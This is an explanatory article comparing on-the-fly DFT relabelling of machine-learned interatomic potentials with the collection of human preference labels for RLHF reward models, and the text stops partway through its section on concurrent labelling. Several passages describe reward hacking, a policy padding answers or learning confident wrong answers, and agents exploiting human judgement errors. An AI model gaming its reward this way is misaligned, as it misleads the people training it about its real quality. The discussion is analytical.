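# Correcting a learned model with fresh labels: density functional theory on demand and human preferences on demand

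## Learned potentials, reward models and the references behind them

A machine-learned interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. Researchers fit it to quantum-mechanical calculations, which are accurate but slow. A reward model predicts which outputs of an AI system people will prefer, and developers fit it to choices that people have made between such outputs. Each model is a fast substitute for a slower reference, the source of the labels it has to match. Each is reliable only near its training data, but simulations soon reach atomic arrangements that the data do not cover, and AI systems in training soon produce outputs unlike any that people compared. The usual remedy is to get labels for the new cases from the reference and refit the model.

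### Simulating atoms

*A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (Jacobs, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) defines such a potential as a function that takes the positions and chemical elements of a set of atoms and returns their total energy. Differentiating the energy normally gives the forces, since the force on an atom is the downhill slope of the energy as that atom moves, F = −∇E. The function is mainly used for molecular dynamics, which simulates matter by moving its atoms in tiny time steps. At each step, a program computes the force on every atom and then moves the atoms according to Newton's laws. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used steps of 0.5 femtoseconds to simulate water in *Assessment of First-Principles Methods in Modeling the Melting Properties of Water*. At that step size, simulating one nanosecond takes two million steps.

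Ideally the forces would come straight from quantum mechanics, but the computation needed to solve the Schrödinger equation grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Density functional theory (DFT) avoids this by working with the electron density, which is the amount of electronic charge at each point in space. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this reformulation is exact in principle. However, one term in the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, is unknown. It accounts for the subtler quantum interactions among electrons, and practitioners have to choose among hundreds of approximations to it, such as PBE and SCAN. With the less demanding approximations, the computation grows as the cube of the system's size, so twice as many atoms take about eight times the work. With the more accurate ones,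 it grows faster.

Running DFT at every step limits a simulation to few atoms and short times. Older potentials with fixed formulas were fast enough but seldom described a particular material accurately. Learned potentials come much closer to DFT's accuracy. Jacobs and colleagues put the typical error of learned potentials at a few to tens of millielectronvolts per atom, often a tenth of the error of fixed formulas.

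### Extrapolation holes

A learned potential is accurate because its functional form is very flexible, but nothing constrains that form where there are no data. *Hyperactive Learning for Data-Driven Interatomic Potentials* (van der Oord, Sachs and colleagues, 2022) describes the deep, unphysical energy minima that result, known as holes, in which a simulation gets stuck or becomes numerically unstable.

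The gaps in the training data are systematic. According to *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials* (2026), structures whose atoms sit too close together rarely enter a training set because DFT assigns them very high energies. The potential therefore lacks data on arrangements to which it should assign high energies. Zheng and Fung (2026), in *Improving Reliability of Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials With Physics-Informed Pretraining*, point out that heat, deformation and chemical reactions routinely take simulations outside the region the data cover, and that an error at one step carries over into the next.

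*Teachers that teach the irrelevant* (Yuan and Head-Gordon, 2025) describes how a learned potential fails in simulations of a single aspirin molecule. In one failure, the angle between two hydrogen atoms on the same carbon shrinks until they collide and an enormous force throws them apart. In another, a hydrogen atom drifts away from its carbon, but the predicted energy hardly changes, so nothing pulls it back. Bonds broke within tens of picoseconds at 500 K, a temperature far too low to break up the real molecule. A simulation of liquid water failed just as quickly, because a hole in the potential at bond angles above 150° let one molecule open until it was nearly straight and ran into its neighbours. More training data lowered the potential's error on aspirin test structures without making the simulation noticeably more stable, so a low average error on familiar structures is a poor guide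 to how a potential behaves outside them.

Some holes do little harm. *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026) reports a potential that let a few lead atoms settle 1.3 to 1.7 Å apart, compared with roughly 3.5 Å in the solid metal. These structures never appeared in the study's broad sampling of lead's thermodynamic states, which suggests that the holes were too small to affect the phase diagram. "Foundation" potentials, whose training data span many materials, have not solved the problem. *Emergent Fatigue Dynamics from Foundational Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports spurious fluctuations in the energy of a perfect crystal stretched to low density, and warns users about extrapolation that gives no outward sign.

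Errors that make a structure's energy too high are easier to miss than errors that make it too low. *How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) contrasts a false minimum, which a simulation enters easily and leaves with difficulty, with a false maximum, which keeps the simulation from reaching a structure that really exists. In the second case, nothing in the simulation's trajectory looks wrong.

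### Policies and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Here the policy is usually a language model, and its action is the text it produces in response to a prompt. Training requires a numerical reward for each action, but for most of what people want from a language model, nobody can write a formula for that reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as replacing the formula with human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) sets out the basic recipe. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's request. They collect preference labels, each recording one person's choice between two or more outputs for the same prompt, and fit a reward model to them.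 The policy then generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

A choice is not a score, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for outputs A and B. If the scores are equal, the probability that A is chosen is one half. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 95% if A leads by three. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the labels. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score for a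 prompt doesn't change them. Energies also have an arbitrary zero, but energy differences have physical units, whereas the size of a reward difference reflects how consistently people choose one output over the other. The formula also assumes that each output has a single score, so if two groups of people want different things, the model treats their disagreement as noise.

Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective" and lists a bias towards length among its problems. Suppose that in the first batch of labels people mostly preferred the longer answer because it contained more information. A reward model that has learned only to favour length will fit those labels quite well. Training then pushes the policy towards longer answers and eventually towards padding, which scores increasingly well although no one has compared a padded answer with a concise one. Kaufmann and colleagues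 use the established term, reward hacking, for behaviour that maximises the specified reward while departing from what its designers intended. As with the colliding hydrogen atoms, the learned function is wrong in the attractive direction, and there are no data to correct it.

Errors in a learned potential and in a reward model both have an exponential effect on what gets sampled. Given enough time, molecular dynamics at temperature T visits an arrangement of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. RLHF commonly includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If β is the weight of that penalty, r(x,y) is the reward for output y given prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of producing that output, the ideal policy produces y with probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). At room temperature kT is about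 0.026 electronvolts, so an energy that is 0.26 electronvolts too low makes an arrangement some 20,000 times too common relative to one with the correct energy. An inflated reward likewise makes an output too common, and the effect is stronger when β is smaller. An output whose score is too low almost never appears in the policy's samples, much like the structure behind a false maximum, so people have little chance to correct the score.

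The parallel is limited here because Newton's laws stay the same throughout a simulation, while the policy is a learned model that each update moves towards higher scores. How quickly it reaches outputs that the reward model scores wrongly depends on how hard and how long its developers train it.

### The loop and its four steps

*Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) describes repairing a learned potential as a four-step cycle. RLHF with repeated labelling fits the same scheme.

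| Step | Interatomic potential | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | A simulation on the current potential generates arrangements of atoms | The current policy generates outputs |
| Select | An acquisition criterion picks arrangements for calculation | An acquisition criterion picks outputs for people to judge |
| Label | DFT computes the energy and forces | A person chooses between outputs |
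| Update | Researchers refit the potential and carry on simulating | Developers refit the reward model and carry on training the policy |

An acquisition criterion is the rule for choosing which cases to send to the reference. It can be an uncertainty threshold above which a simulation stops for a DFT calculation, or simply a random draw from the policy's latest answers for people to compare.

DFT labelling tends to fail where the model most needs correcting. Fletcher, Bartók and Pártay (2025) found in *Optimal Autonomous MLIP Dataset Building* that they could not add hole structures to their training data for magnesium, because DFT calculations on such tightly packed atoms typically fail numerically. They had to stop the exploration earlier, while the arrangements still resembled physical ones. Human labelling rarely fails this way, because a person shown two bad answers can nearly always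 pick one, though the choice may not be useful.

### Fitting error and reference error

Fresh labels from the reference reduce a learned model's fitting error, which is the difference between the model's prediction and the value the reference would give. They don't change the reference error, the difference between the reference's value and what is true or wanted.

Models of water can have both fitting error and reference error. Li and colleagues compared four potentials, some their own and some from other groups, all fitted to the same functional, revPBE0-D3. The density of liquid water at the melting point ranged from 0.895 to 1.073 grams per cubic centimetre. A single functional implies a single density, so much of that spread must come from the fitting, although some may reflect differences in how the groups ran their DFT calculations. The team then fitted a potential to a different functional,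 SCAN, and found that the simulated ice melted at 330 K, about 57 K above the real melting point of 273.15 K. Most of that difference is probably reference error, which more SCAN labels would not remove.

The word "probably" is needed because a melting point takes too much simulation to compute directly with DFT, so every such figure also contains some fitting error, which can be large. Two of the revPBE0-D3 potentials, whose training data came from the same DFT program and settings, gave melting points of 303 K and 267 K, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of training structures. When they ran a short simulation with DFT itself, the liquid's structure closely matched that of the 303 K potential. The 267 K potential was less faithful to DFT but closer to the experimental melting point, apparently because its fitting error offset part of the reference error. Judging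 the two by agreement with experiment alone would therefore have picked the wrong one as the better fit.

Reference error shrinks when the reference improves. *Matlantis-PFP v8* (2026) reports that a commercial potential's average error on the melting points of several materials fell from 279 K to 133 K when the newer functional r²SCAN replaced PBE as the source of labels. But a functional that requires more computation does not guarantee a smaller error. In *Understanding the Density Maximum of Water with Machine Learned Potentials* (2026), Song, Liu and colleagues used a functional from a more computationally demanding class and reproduced how water's density changes with temperature very well, yet their ice melted at 314 K instead of 273 K.

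With preferences, the padded answer is an example of fitting error. The reward model ranks it above the concise answer, but people who saw the two together would choose the concise one, so a single new label exposes the mistake. Suppose instead that people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, and that the reward model predicts their choice perfectly. Its fitting error is zero, but training will still teach the policy to be confidently wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues note the concern that agents may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. A prediction about water can be checked with a thermometer, and some prompts have answers that anyone can check, but for many other prompts no measurement can show what people ought to have preferred.

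### Is the human loop worse?

People may be slower and more expensive than a computer, they may contradict themselves and one another, and the model in training may fool them. These are four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. Speed is the time between the learned model moving outside its data and a corrected version being in use, which includes both labelling and refitting. Cost depends on the price of a label and how much information it provides. Noise is the scatter between repeated answers to the same question, and averaging reduces it but leaves any systematic bias. Exploitability is the degree to which the model in training can influence what the reference returns, or benefit from errors the reference already makes.

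The last claim is less safe than it looks. A DFT program receives coordinates and cannot be swayed, as a person can, by text the policy has learned to write, but a simulation still settles wherever the functional puts the energy too low. Relabelling with DFT also does not always produce a reliable potential. Yuan and Head-Gordon recount earlier work by Guan and co-workers on hydrogen combustion, in which simulations were still sporadically unstable after 50 rounds of relabelling with 46,182 additional DFT calculations.

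Comparing the two loops means drawing an analogy between fields that have developed largely separately. Most of the evidence concerns only one field. Chepkasov and colleagues survey more than seventy studies of potentials, while Kaufmann and colleagues and Lambert write about human feedback. A figure for the noise of a DFT label, or for the computation it requires, therefore rarely has a matching figure for a human preference label from the same experiment, or even in the same units.

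## How a simulation calls for its own quantum calculations

The relabelling loop can run inside a simulation, with the program deciding at every time step whether to trust the potential or run DFT. One cycle then has six steps:

1. The potential predicts the force on every atom.
2. Without running DFT, the program computes a measure of uncertainty or extrapolation for the arrangement.
3. If the measure is below a set threshold, the atoms move and the next time step begins.
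4. Otherwise the program pauses the simulation and runs DFT on the arrangement.
5. It adds the DFT energy and forces to the training set and refits the potential.
6. The simulation resumes with forces from the refitted potential.

Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues (2019), in *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events*, ran this cycle on 32 atoms of aluminium with the program FLARE. FLARE started with no training data, so it first ran a DFT calculation on the starting crystal. It called DFT often for about 30 time steps and much less often after that, making fewer than 50 calls in the first 5 picoseconds. The researchers then sped the atoms up to an instantaneous temperature of 10,000 K, and the crystal melted. The atomic arrangements in the liquid differed greatly from those in the training set, so FLARE made a burst of new DFT calls before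 the rate fell again. The whole 10-picosecond run took fewer than 100 calls.

Refitting the model mid-run changes the energy surface on which the atoms move. Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, describe how this can spoil a structure relaxation, which moves atoms to lower their energy until they reach a minimum. If a refit raises the predicted energies, arrangements evaluated afterwards look worse than one evaluated before, and the program may wrongly identify the earlier one as a minimum. Rerunning the relaxation or using a stopping rule based only on forces avoids the error. Refitting a reward model during training likewise changes the objective that the policy is being trained to meet.

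### From fixed intervals to triggers

In 2004, Gábor Csányi, Alessandro De Vita and co-workers proposed "learning on the fly", in which a program adjusts a potential's parameters to quantum-mechanical results while the simulation runs. According to Huang and von Lilienfeld's *Ab initio machine learning in chemical compound space* (2021), the work covered silicon systems of up to about 200,000 atoms, with a rather approximate quantum method as the reference. This early version fitted the potential to the current quantum data and discarded the old. In 2015, Zhenwei Li, James Kermode and De Vita kept the old data, so the database grew during the simulation. Podryabinkin and Shapeev credit this version with cutting the number of quantum calculations by a factor of 30.

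These schemes ran a quantum calculation after a fixed number of time steps, for example every 30, whether or not one was needed. Vandermause and colleagues explain why the 2015 version did so: its internal error estimate did not correlate with its true error, so DFT had to be run to measure the potential's error. A trigger removes the need for scheduled calculations if it is fast enough to compute at every step and its value rises when the potential is unreliable. Three kinds of trigger are common, based on extrapolation, statistical variance and disagreement between several potentials.

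### The extrapolation grade

Podryabinkin and Shapeev worked with potentials that are linear in their adjustable parameters:

E(x) = θ₁b₁(x) + θ₂b₂(x) + … + θₘbₘ(x)

The features b₁ to bₘ are fixed functions of the atoms' positions, and fitting determines the parameters θ₁ to θₘ. It takes m independent energies to determine m parameters, so the method keeps an "active set" of m training arrangements. Their features form the rows of a square matrix A. For a new arrangement x*, with features b(x*), the program computes

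c = b(x*) A⁻¹  and  γ(x*) = max |cₖ|

where γ is the extrapolation grade. The numbers in c are the weights with which the active set's feature vectors add up to the new one. Because the potential is linear, the same weights give the new energy, E(x*) = Σ cₖE(xₖ). If no weight exceeds 1 in size, the potential is interpolating. If one of them is 3, any error in the corresponding training energy enters the prediction three times over.

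Suppose there are two features, the active set consists of arrangements with features (1,0) and (0,1), and the threshold is 2. An arrangement with features (0.5,0.5) is half of the first plus half of the second, so its grade is 0.5 and the program uses the potential. An arrangement with features (3,1) is three times the first plus the second, so its grade is 3 and the program runs DFT on it.

The new arrangement then replaces (1,0), the member of the active set with the largest weight. This swap lowers the grade of an arrangement at (2,0) from 2 to 0.67, because that arrangement now equals two thirds of (3,1) minus two thirds of (0,1). An arrangement at (0,3) still has a grade of 3, because the new data extended the coverage in only one direction.

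The swap also raises the determinant of A from 1 to 3. In two dimensions, the determinant's absolute value is the area of the parallelogram spanned by the two feature vectors, and in general it is a volume. By D-optimality, a criterion from the statistics of experimental design, the best training set is the one with the largest such volume, because noise in the labels then has the least effect on the fitted parameters. The MaxVol algorithm enlarges the volume by swaps. Replacing row k of A with the new features multiplies the volume by |cₖ|, so the grade is also the largest factor by which a single swap could enlarge it.

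The same method extends to potentials that are not linear in their parameters. *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each feature is the derivative of the predicted energy with respect to one parameter. Arrangements removed from the active set stay in the training data.

Podryabinkin and Shapeev use a toy problem to show why coverage can matter more than average accuracy. A single coordinate x runs from −4 to 4, and the true energy, in units of kT, is x² + x³exp(−x²/2). They approximate it with θ₁x² + θ₂x³. A least-squares fit, weighted by how often a simulation would visit each point, gives 0.93x² + 0.21x³. This fit is accurate near the bottom of the energy well, where the simulation spends nearly all its time, but at x = −4 it gives an energy of about 1.4 instead of 16. To the left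 of x = −3 the fitted energy falls without limit, and the simulation will eventually enter this extrapolation hole. Choosing the training points that give the largest determinant selects x = −4 and x = 4, the two ends of the range, and the fit to them is almost exactly x². Its typical error is 0.46, compared with 0.25 for the least-squares fit, but it keeps the simulation inside the range.

The grade γ depends only on the atoms' positions, so it measures how novel an arrangement is. Whether novelty predicts error has to be tested. In simulations of lithium, 95% of arrangements had a typical force error between 0.04γ and 0.22γ electronvolts per ångström. The error can vary more than fivefold at a given grade, so the grade is precise enough for deciding when to run DFT but too imprecise to serve as an error bar.

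### The lithium tests

Podryabinkin and Shapeev tested different thresholds on 128 lithium atoms at 300 K. A higher threshold allows more extrapolation before the program runs a DFT calculation.

| Threshold for γ | DFT calculations | Root-mean-square force error (eV/Å) | Largest force error (eV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,712 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 1.1 | 1,958 | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 873 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
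| 11 | 397 | 0.016 | 0.31 |

From the lowest threshold to the highest, the number of calculations fell by a factor of nine and the typical error barely changed, but the largest error more than doubled. The largest error varies erratically, as the value at 1.1 shows, but one very wrong force can be enough to send a simulation into a hole. Podryabinkin and Shapeev recommend a threshold between 2 and 11.

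They also measured how long simulations ran at lithium's melting temperature before failing, counting a run as failed once two atoms came within 1.5 Å of each other. With a potential trained in advance and never updated, half of the runs had failed after about 15 picoseconds. Adding a DFT calculation every 100 steps moved the point at which half had failed to about 150 picoseconds, but required 1,500 extra calculations. When the extrapolation grade triggered the calculations instead, the team simulated half a microsecond without a failure, using only about 50 extra calculations. Five of those fell in the first 150 picoseconds, 300 times fewer than the fixed interval required over the same simulated time.

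The fixed interval performs badly because most scheduled calculations fall on arrangements that the potential already handles, while the atoms can reach arrangements it handles poorly between one calculation and the next. The comparison is not quite fair to the 2015 scheme, which used an interval of 30 steps at a much lower temperature. Podryabinkin and Shapeev acknowledge this and expect that a shorter interval would have been more reliable but required more computation. But they also left out fixed-interval runs that failed within the first 5 picoseconds, which makes the fixed interval look better than it was. The half-microsecond is an effective total from the parallel replica method, which runs copies of a system side by side and combines their simulated time. Lithium is also an easy case because it is a single element with one valence electron per atom.

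Another of their runs shows a drawback of refitting. They took a potential trained on solid lithium at 450 K and raised the temperature to 900 K. The crystal melted after about 200 femtoseconds, and most of the learning took place in the next 100 femtoseconds. Potentials trained only on the solid had force errors of around 12 eV/Å on the liquid, which made them useless there. Training on arrangements from the 900 K run reduced the error on the liquid to 0.062 eV/Å, but the resulting potential had an error of 0.030 eV/Å on the solid at 300 K, compared with 0.016 eV/Å for a potential trained at that temperature. A potential with a fixed number of parameters fits each region less closely when it has to cover more of them.

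### Variance in FLARE and VASP

FLARE uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the force on an atom from the forces on similar atoms in the training set. A function called the kernel, k, measures how similar two atomic environments are. The model gives each prediction a variance as well as a value:

σ²(x) = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

The first term, k(x,x), is the uncertainty about environment x before the model has any data. The second term is how much the training data reduce this uncertainty. In it, the vector k(x) contains the similarity of x to each training environment, the matrix K contains the similarities of the training environments to one another, I is the identity matrix, and σₙ is a noise level. The two terms nearly cancel when x closely matches a training environment, but if x resembles nothing in the training set, k(x) is close to zero and nearly all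 of the initial uncertainty remains.

The program calls DFT when σ exceeds a chosen multiple of the noise level σₙ for any component of the force on any atom. σₙ represents errors that more data of the same kind would not remove, which arise because FLARE's model considers only pairs and triples of atoms within a cutoff distance. The program estimates σₙ from the data and updates it as the training set grows, so the threshold changes too. When the aluminium crystal melted, σₙ rose sharply because the liquid is harder to describe, and FLARE used roughly as many DFT calls for the liquid as for the solid.

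The variance cannot exceed k(x,x). In a test on aluminium, Vandermause and colleagues found that the variance was close to this limit once the atoms were displaced by more than 20% of the crystal's repeat distance, and that the actual error was then much larger than the estimate. The variance can still trigger a new quantum calculation in such cases if the limit is above the threshold, but it no longer indicates how large the error is.

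The best-known FLARE result concerns silver iodide, whose silver ions move almost as freely as in a liquid above 420 K. Vandermause and colleagues trained a potential during a 15-picosecond simulation of 48 atoms, raising the temperature at 5 and 10 picoseconds. They set the threshold at twice the noise level. The run used 39 DFT calculations, and after each one FLARE added the ten most uncertain atomic environments to the training set. With this fairly tolerant threshold, more than a picosecond passed between the first rise in temperature and the next DFT call.

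The team then converted the potential into a faster tabulated form and simulated 10,976 atoms for a nanosecond at each of ten temperatures. Silver diffusion rose abruptly between 400 and 450 K, as expected. The energy barrier to diffusion was 0.107 electronvolts, compared with 0.114 in an earlier simulation run directly on DFT and 0.093 in experiments. The DFT figure is the relevant one for judging the fit, although the earlier simulation used a similar but not identical functional. The 39 calculations were thus enough for the property the team wanted to study, in one material and over one range of temperatures.

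Users of FLARE choose the threshold case by case. *Stability, mechanisms and kinetics of emergence of Au surface reconstructions* (2023), which applies a later version of FLARE to gold surfaces, reports a threshold of 0.01 for most of its systems. That version stopped adjusting the noise level and the model's other settings after the twentieth DFT call.

VASP, a widely used DFT program, contains a related scheme. Jinnouchi, Karsai and Kresse (2019), in *On-the-fly machine learning force field generation*, built it on Bayesian linear regression, which assigns a probability distribution to the potential's parameters instead of a single best value. The spread of this distribution gives an error estimate for each predicted force. In their applications, the program skipped more than 99% of the DFT calculations that a simulation run entirely on DFT would have needed. According to Meng and colleagues,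 VASP can store new DFT results and refit only when the uncertainty or the number of stored arrangements passes a limit.

Timmerman, Medford and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Chemical Complexity Bottleneck in On-the-Fly Machine Learned Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, list similar schemes in the DFT programs CASTEP and SPARC. To save computation, they chose their model's settings by replaying a recorded DFT simulation, but live simulations with those settings often became unstable. A bad prediction in a live run changes the next arrangement of atoms, which cannot happen in a recording, and the error estimate may itself be unreliable for the new arrangement. Testing a reward model only on stored comparisons has the same problem, because the model's mistakes do not change the stored outputs.

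### Committees and rounds of labelling

Disagreement between several potentials can trigger a quantum calculation for almost any type of model. Researchers train a handful of potentials on the same data, starting each from different random parameters. The potentials should agree where data are plentiful, but their predictions usually scatter where no data constrain them. Chepkasov and colleagues trace an early application of this method to Nongnuch Artrith and Jörg Behler, who used it with neural-network potentials in 2012.

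Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DP-GEN*, turned this into an automatic system. For each arrangement, it computes

ε = maxᵢ √⟨‖Fᵢ − ⟨Fᵢ⟩‖²⟩

where Fᵢ is the force that one potential predicts on atom i and the angle brackets denote an average over the committee. The result is the standard deviation of the predicted force on the atom about which the committee disagrees most. The system uses forces because an energy belongs to the whole arrangement, so a severe error around one atom can disappear in the total.

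DP-GEN has two thresholds for ε, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.05 and 0.20 eV/Å for copper. Suppose four potentials predict forces of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 eV/Å on one atom, all in the same direction, and agree closely on every other atom. Then ε is 0.07, which is between the thresholds, so the arrangement becomes a candidate for DFT. If ε were below 0.05, the prediction would already be good enough. If the four forces were 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4, ε would be 0.28 and DP-GEN would discard the arrangement.

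DP-GEN discards the cases with the most disagreement because many of them are unphysical, with atoms almost on top of one another. They tend to appear in the early rounds, when the potential is still poor, and a better potential would not lead the simulation to them. DFT may also fail on them. Because of this upper threshold, DP-GEN relies on labels from less extreme arrangements to correct the potential's worst errors indirectly.

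For copper, Zhang and colleagues explored temperatures up to twice the melting point and pressures up to 50,000 bar. In each round, the system ran hundreds or thousands of short simulations, then randomly selected at most 300 candidates for each type of bulk crystal. After 48 rounds, the simulations had produced 25 million arrangements, and the system had sent 7,646 of them (0.03%) for DFT calculations. The finished potential also gave satisfactory energies for three crystal structures, including the diamond structure, that the team had not explicitly included in the training data or the starting points.

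DP-GEN completes a round of simulations, then labels the selected arrangements together and retrains the committee, so it does not pause a simulation to wait for DFT. The MLIP software package, which grew out of Podryabinkin and Shapeev's work, also departs from the simple cycle. Meng and colleagues explain that it saves an arrangement for later labelling if the grade passes a lower threshold, and stops the simulation at once if the grade passes a higher one. DFT then labels the saved arrangements, the program refits the potential, and the simulation restarts from the beginning. This repeats until a simulation runs to the end without being stopped.

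Working in rounds is practical because a computing cluster can run hundreds of DFT calculations in parallel, while a paused simulation waits for one at a time. FLARE can pause for each calculation because its systems are small. In one aluminium run, a DFT call took a little over a minute on average. Much of the work on potentials corrects the model in rounds rather than continuously, the same schedule as batched collection of preference labels, although a round can run from start to finish without a person in it.

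### When the system is too large for DFT

A learned potential can simulate thousands or millions of atoms, far more than DFT can handle. Usually only a few atoms are in unfamiliar surroundings at any moment. Most learned potentials calculate the total energy as a sum of contributions from each atom, which depend only on the neighbours within a cutoff distance. A program can therefore compute the extrapolation grade for each atom's neighbourhood, cut out the unfamiliar neighbourhoods and run DFT on them.

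If the program cuts out a cluster and places it in a vacuum, the atoms at its edge lose some of their neighbours and have broken bonds that never occur in the simulation. DFT then labels this artificial surface along with the region of interest. Meng and colleagues note that the cluster has to be at least as large as the potential's cutoff radius, and often larger, to keep the surface from disturbing the electrons in the middle.

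*Overcoming the Size Limit of First Principles Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids the vacuum by surrounding the unfamiliar neighbourhood with familiar material. Its program, IDEAL, first cuts out a box somewhat larger than the neighbourhood, trying many positions for the walls and keeping those that give the lowest uncertainty. It then holds the central atoms fixed and shifts the others until the uncertainty around them is as low as possible. IDEAL sends DFT the resulting small structure, in which, ideally, only the centre is unfamiliar.

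Kong and colleagues used this method to simulate the melting of 1.02 million lithium atoms. The simulation took under four days on one graphics processor and 24 ordinary processor cores. They started with a potential trained on smaller lithium systems, which they expected to be sufficient. But in the larger simulation the program detected arrangements it had not detected before, so the simulation needed further DFT calculations. Rare local arrangements are more likely to appear when there are more atoms, so a potential that is reliable for a small system may still need correcting in a large one.

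Max Hodapp and Alexander Shapeev took a different approach to simulating a screw dislocation (a line defect whose movement lets a metal deform) in tungsten. According to Chepkasov and colleagues, the program detected unfamiliar neighbourhoods of about 100 atoms in cells of several thousand. It then rebuilt each one as a small repeating structure, which removed the artificial boundary. Using training sets of only 20 to 40 such structures, Hodapp and Shapeev calculated that moving the dislocation takes a stress of 2.29 gigapascals. Earlier DFT estimates range from 1.71 to 2.8 gigapascals, so the new value is plausible, but the range is too wide to test it closely.

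Meng and colleagues avoid cutting by training on small repeating cells, which start at two atoms and grow in stages. They run 24 simulations in parallel at different temperatures and degrees of compression or stretching. The resulting potentials for potassium and a sodium-potassium alloy agreed well with DFT and also described boundaries between solid and liquid, which the training cells are too small to contain.

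Human feedback has no general equivalent of these methods. They work because the energy of a large system is closely approximated by a sum of local parts. A judgement about a long answer is not a sum of judgements about its paragraphs, since two paragraphs may each be good but contradict each other. Developers therefore cannot safely reduce labelling work by showing people only the passage for which the reward model's prediction is uncertain.

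### Fine-tuning pretrained potentials

The potentials described so far started from little or no data and served one material or a small family of materials. Many researchers now start from a foundation potential and use the loop to choose more training data for it. Chepkasov and colleagues report that a growing share of publications on learned potentials involves fine-tuning. One reason is a weakness called softening. At surfaces, at defects and in the middle of chemical reactions, the energy that foundation potentials predict tends to rise too gently as the atoms move away from a stable arrangement.

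The loop has the same four steps, but each may look different. Researchers often use the foundation potential to generate a large pool of arrangements, score them all at once and label a batch. Scoring can also use what the potential has already learned, because the network represents each arrangement as a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists indicates how different the arrangements are. Selecting arrangements far from the labelled ones avoids the need to train a committee of large models. Fine-tuning during a live simulation is also possible, but according to Timmerman and colleagues it had only recently emerged by 2024, and connecting the separate machine-learning and DFT programs made the software considerably harder to install and maintain.

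Retraining a foundation potential on a few hundred structures of one material may make it less accurate on everything else, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Chepkasov and colleagues review several safeguards. Radova and co-workers retrain only the upper layers of MACE-MP, a widely used foundation potential. Karimitari and co-workers give a related potential two output stages on top of a shared network. They train one on new catalyst data and continue training the other on 30,000 structures from a general dataset, so the shared network has to remain accurate for both. The RLHF penalty for drifting away from the starting model likewise limits how much training can change the original behaviour.

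Forgetting matters more when fine-tuning is part of a loop, because each round can cause more of it. In a tutorial that Chepkasov and colleagues also cover, Liu and co-workers warn that continual active learning on a foundation potential may cause forgetting unless researchers take such precautions. They list using uncertainty to build fine-tuning datasets automatically as an open problem.

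## How human preferences are collected while a policy trains

A simulation can run DFT at any hour because DFT is a program on the computing cluster. People work limited hours, need instructions and an interface, and sometimes answer carelessly. Developers who want human judgements while a policy trains therefore have to run a labelling operation alongside the training, and running it usually takes far longer than making any single judgement.

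### One judgement and one full cycle

A full cycle starts when the current policy generates outputs. The developer sends these to labellers, collects their choices, checks that the labellers are reliable and retrains the reward model on the choices. The cycle ends when the policy is training against the retrained reward model.

Judging can be the quickest part of collecting human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to answer. By comparison, a DFT call in one of FLARE's aluminium runs took over a minute.

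Comparing text takes longer. For Meta's chatbot Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues (2023) had people write a prompt and choose between two answers averaging 234 tokens each. A token is a word or part of a word, so two answers come to roughly 350 words, or about a minute and a half of reading. Even at three minutes per comparison, one person could make more than a hundred in a working day, yet the labels reached Meta's researchers in weekly batches.

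In a live conversation, the labeller has to wait while the model writes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes labelling at Anthropic in which some models typically generated 16 candidate answers and a reward model picked the best. Workers pointed out that conversations with these models were slower, so the team raised their pay.

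Finding suitable labellers can take weeks. According to Lambert, developers have to book labellers for mathematics and coding well in advance, because labelling companies schedule their workers much as AI labs schedule large jobs on their clusters.

Retraining the policy can take more than a day. For the largest Llama 2 model, each iteration of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, took about 330 seconds. Runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations, or about 18 to 37 hours, not counting the time to retrain the reward model. Quality checks have no fixed duration and were the hardest step to speed up.

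### Comparing clips while the policy learns

Christiano and colleagues trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Three processes ran at the same time. The first ran the policy and trained it on the reward model's scores. The second picked pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sent them to a contractor to compare. The third refitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. No process waited for another, so a slow contractor did not stop the training, but the policy spent longer learning from an outdated reward model.

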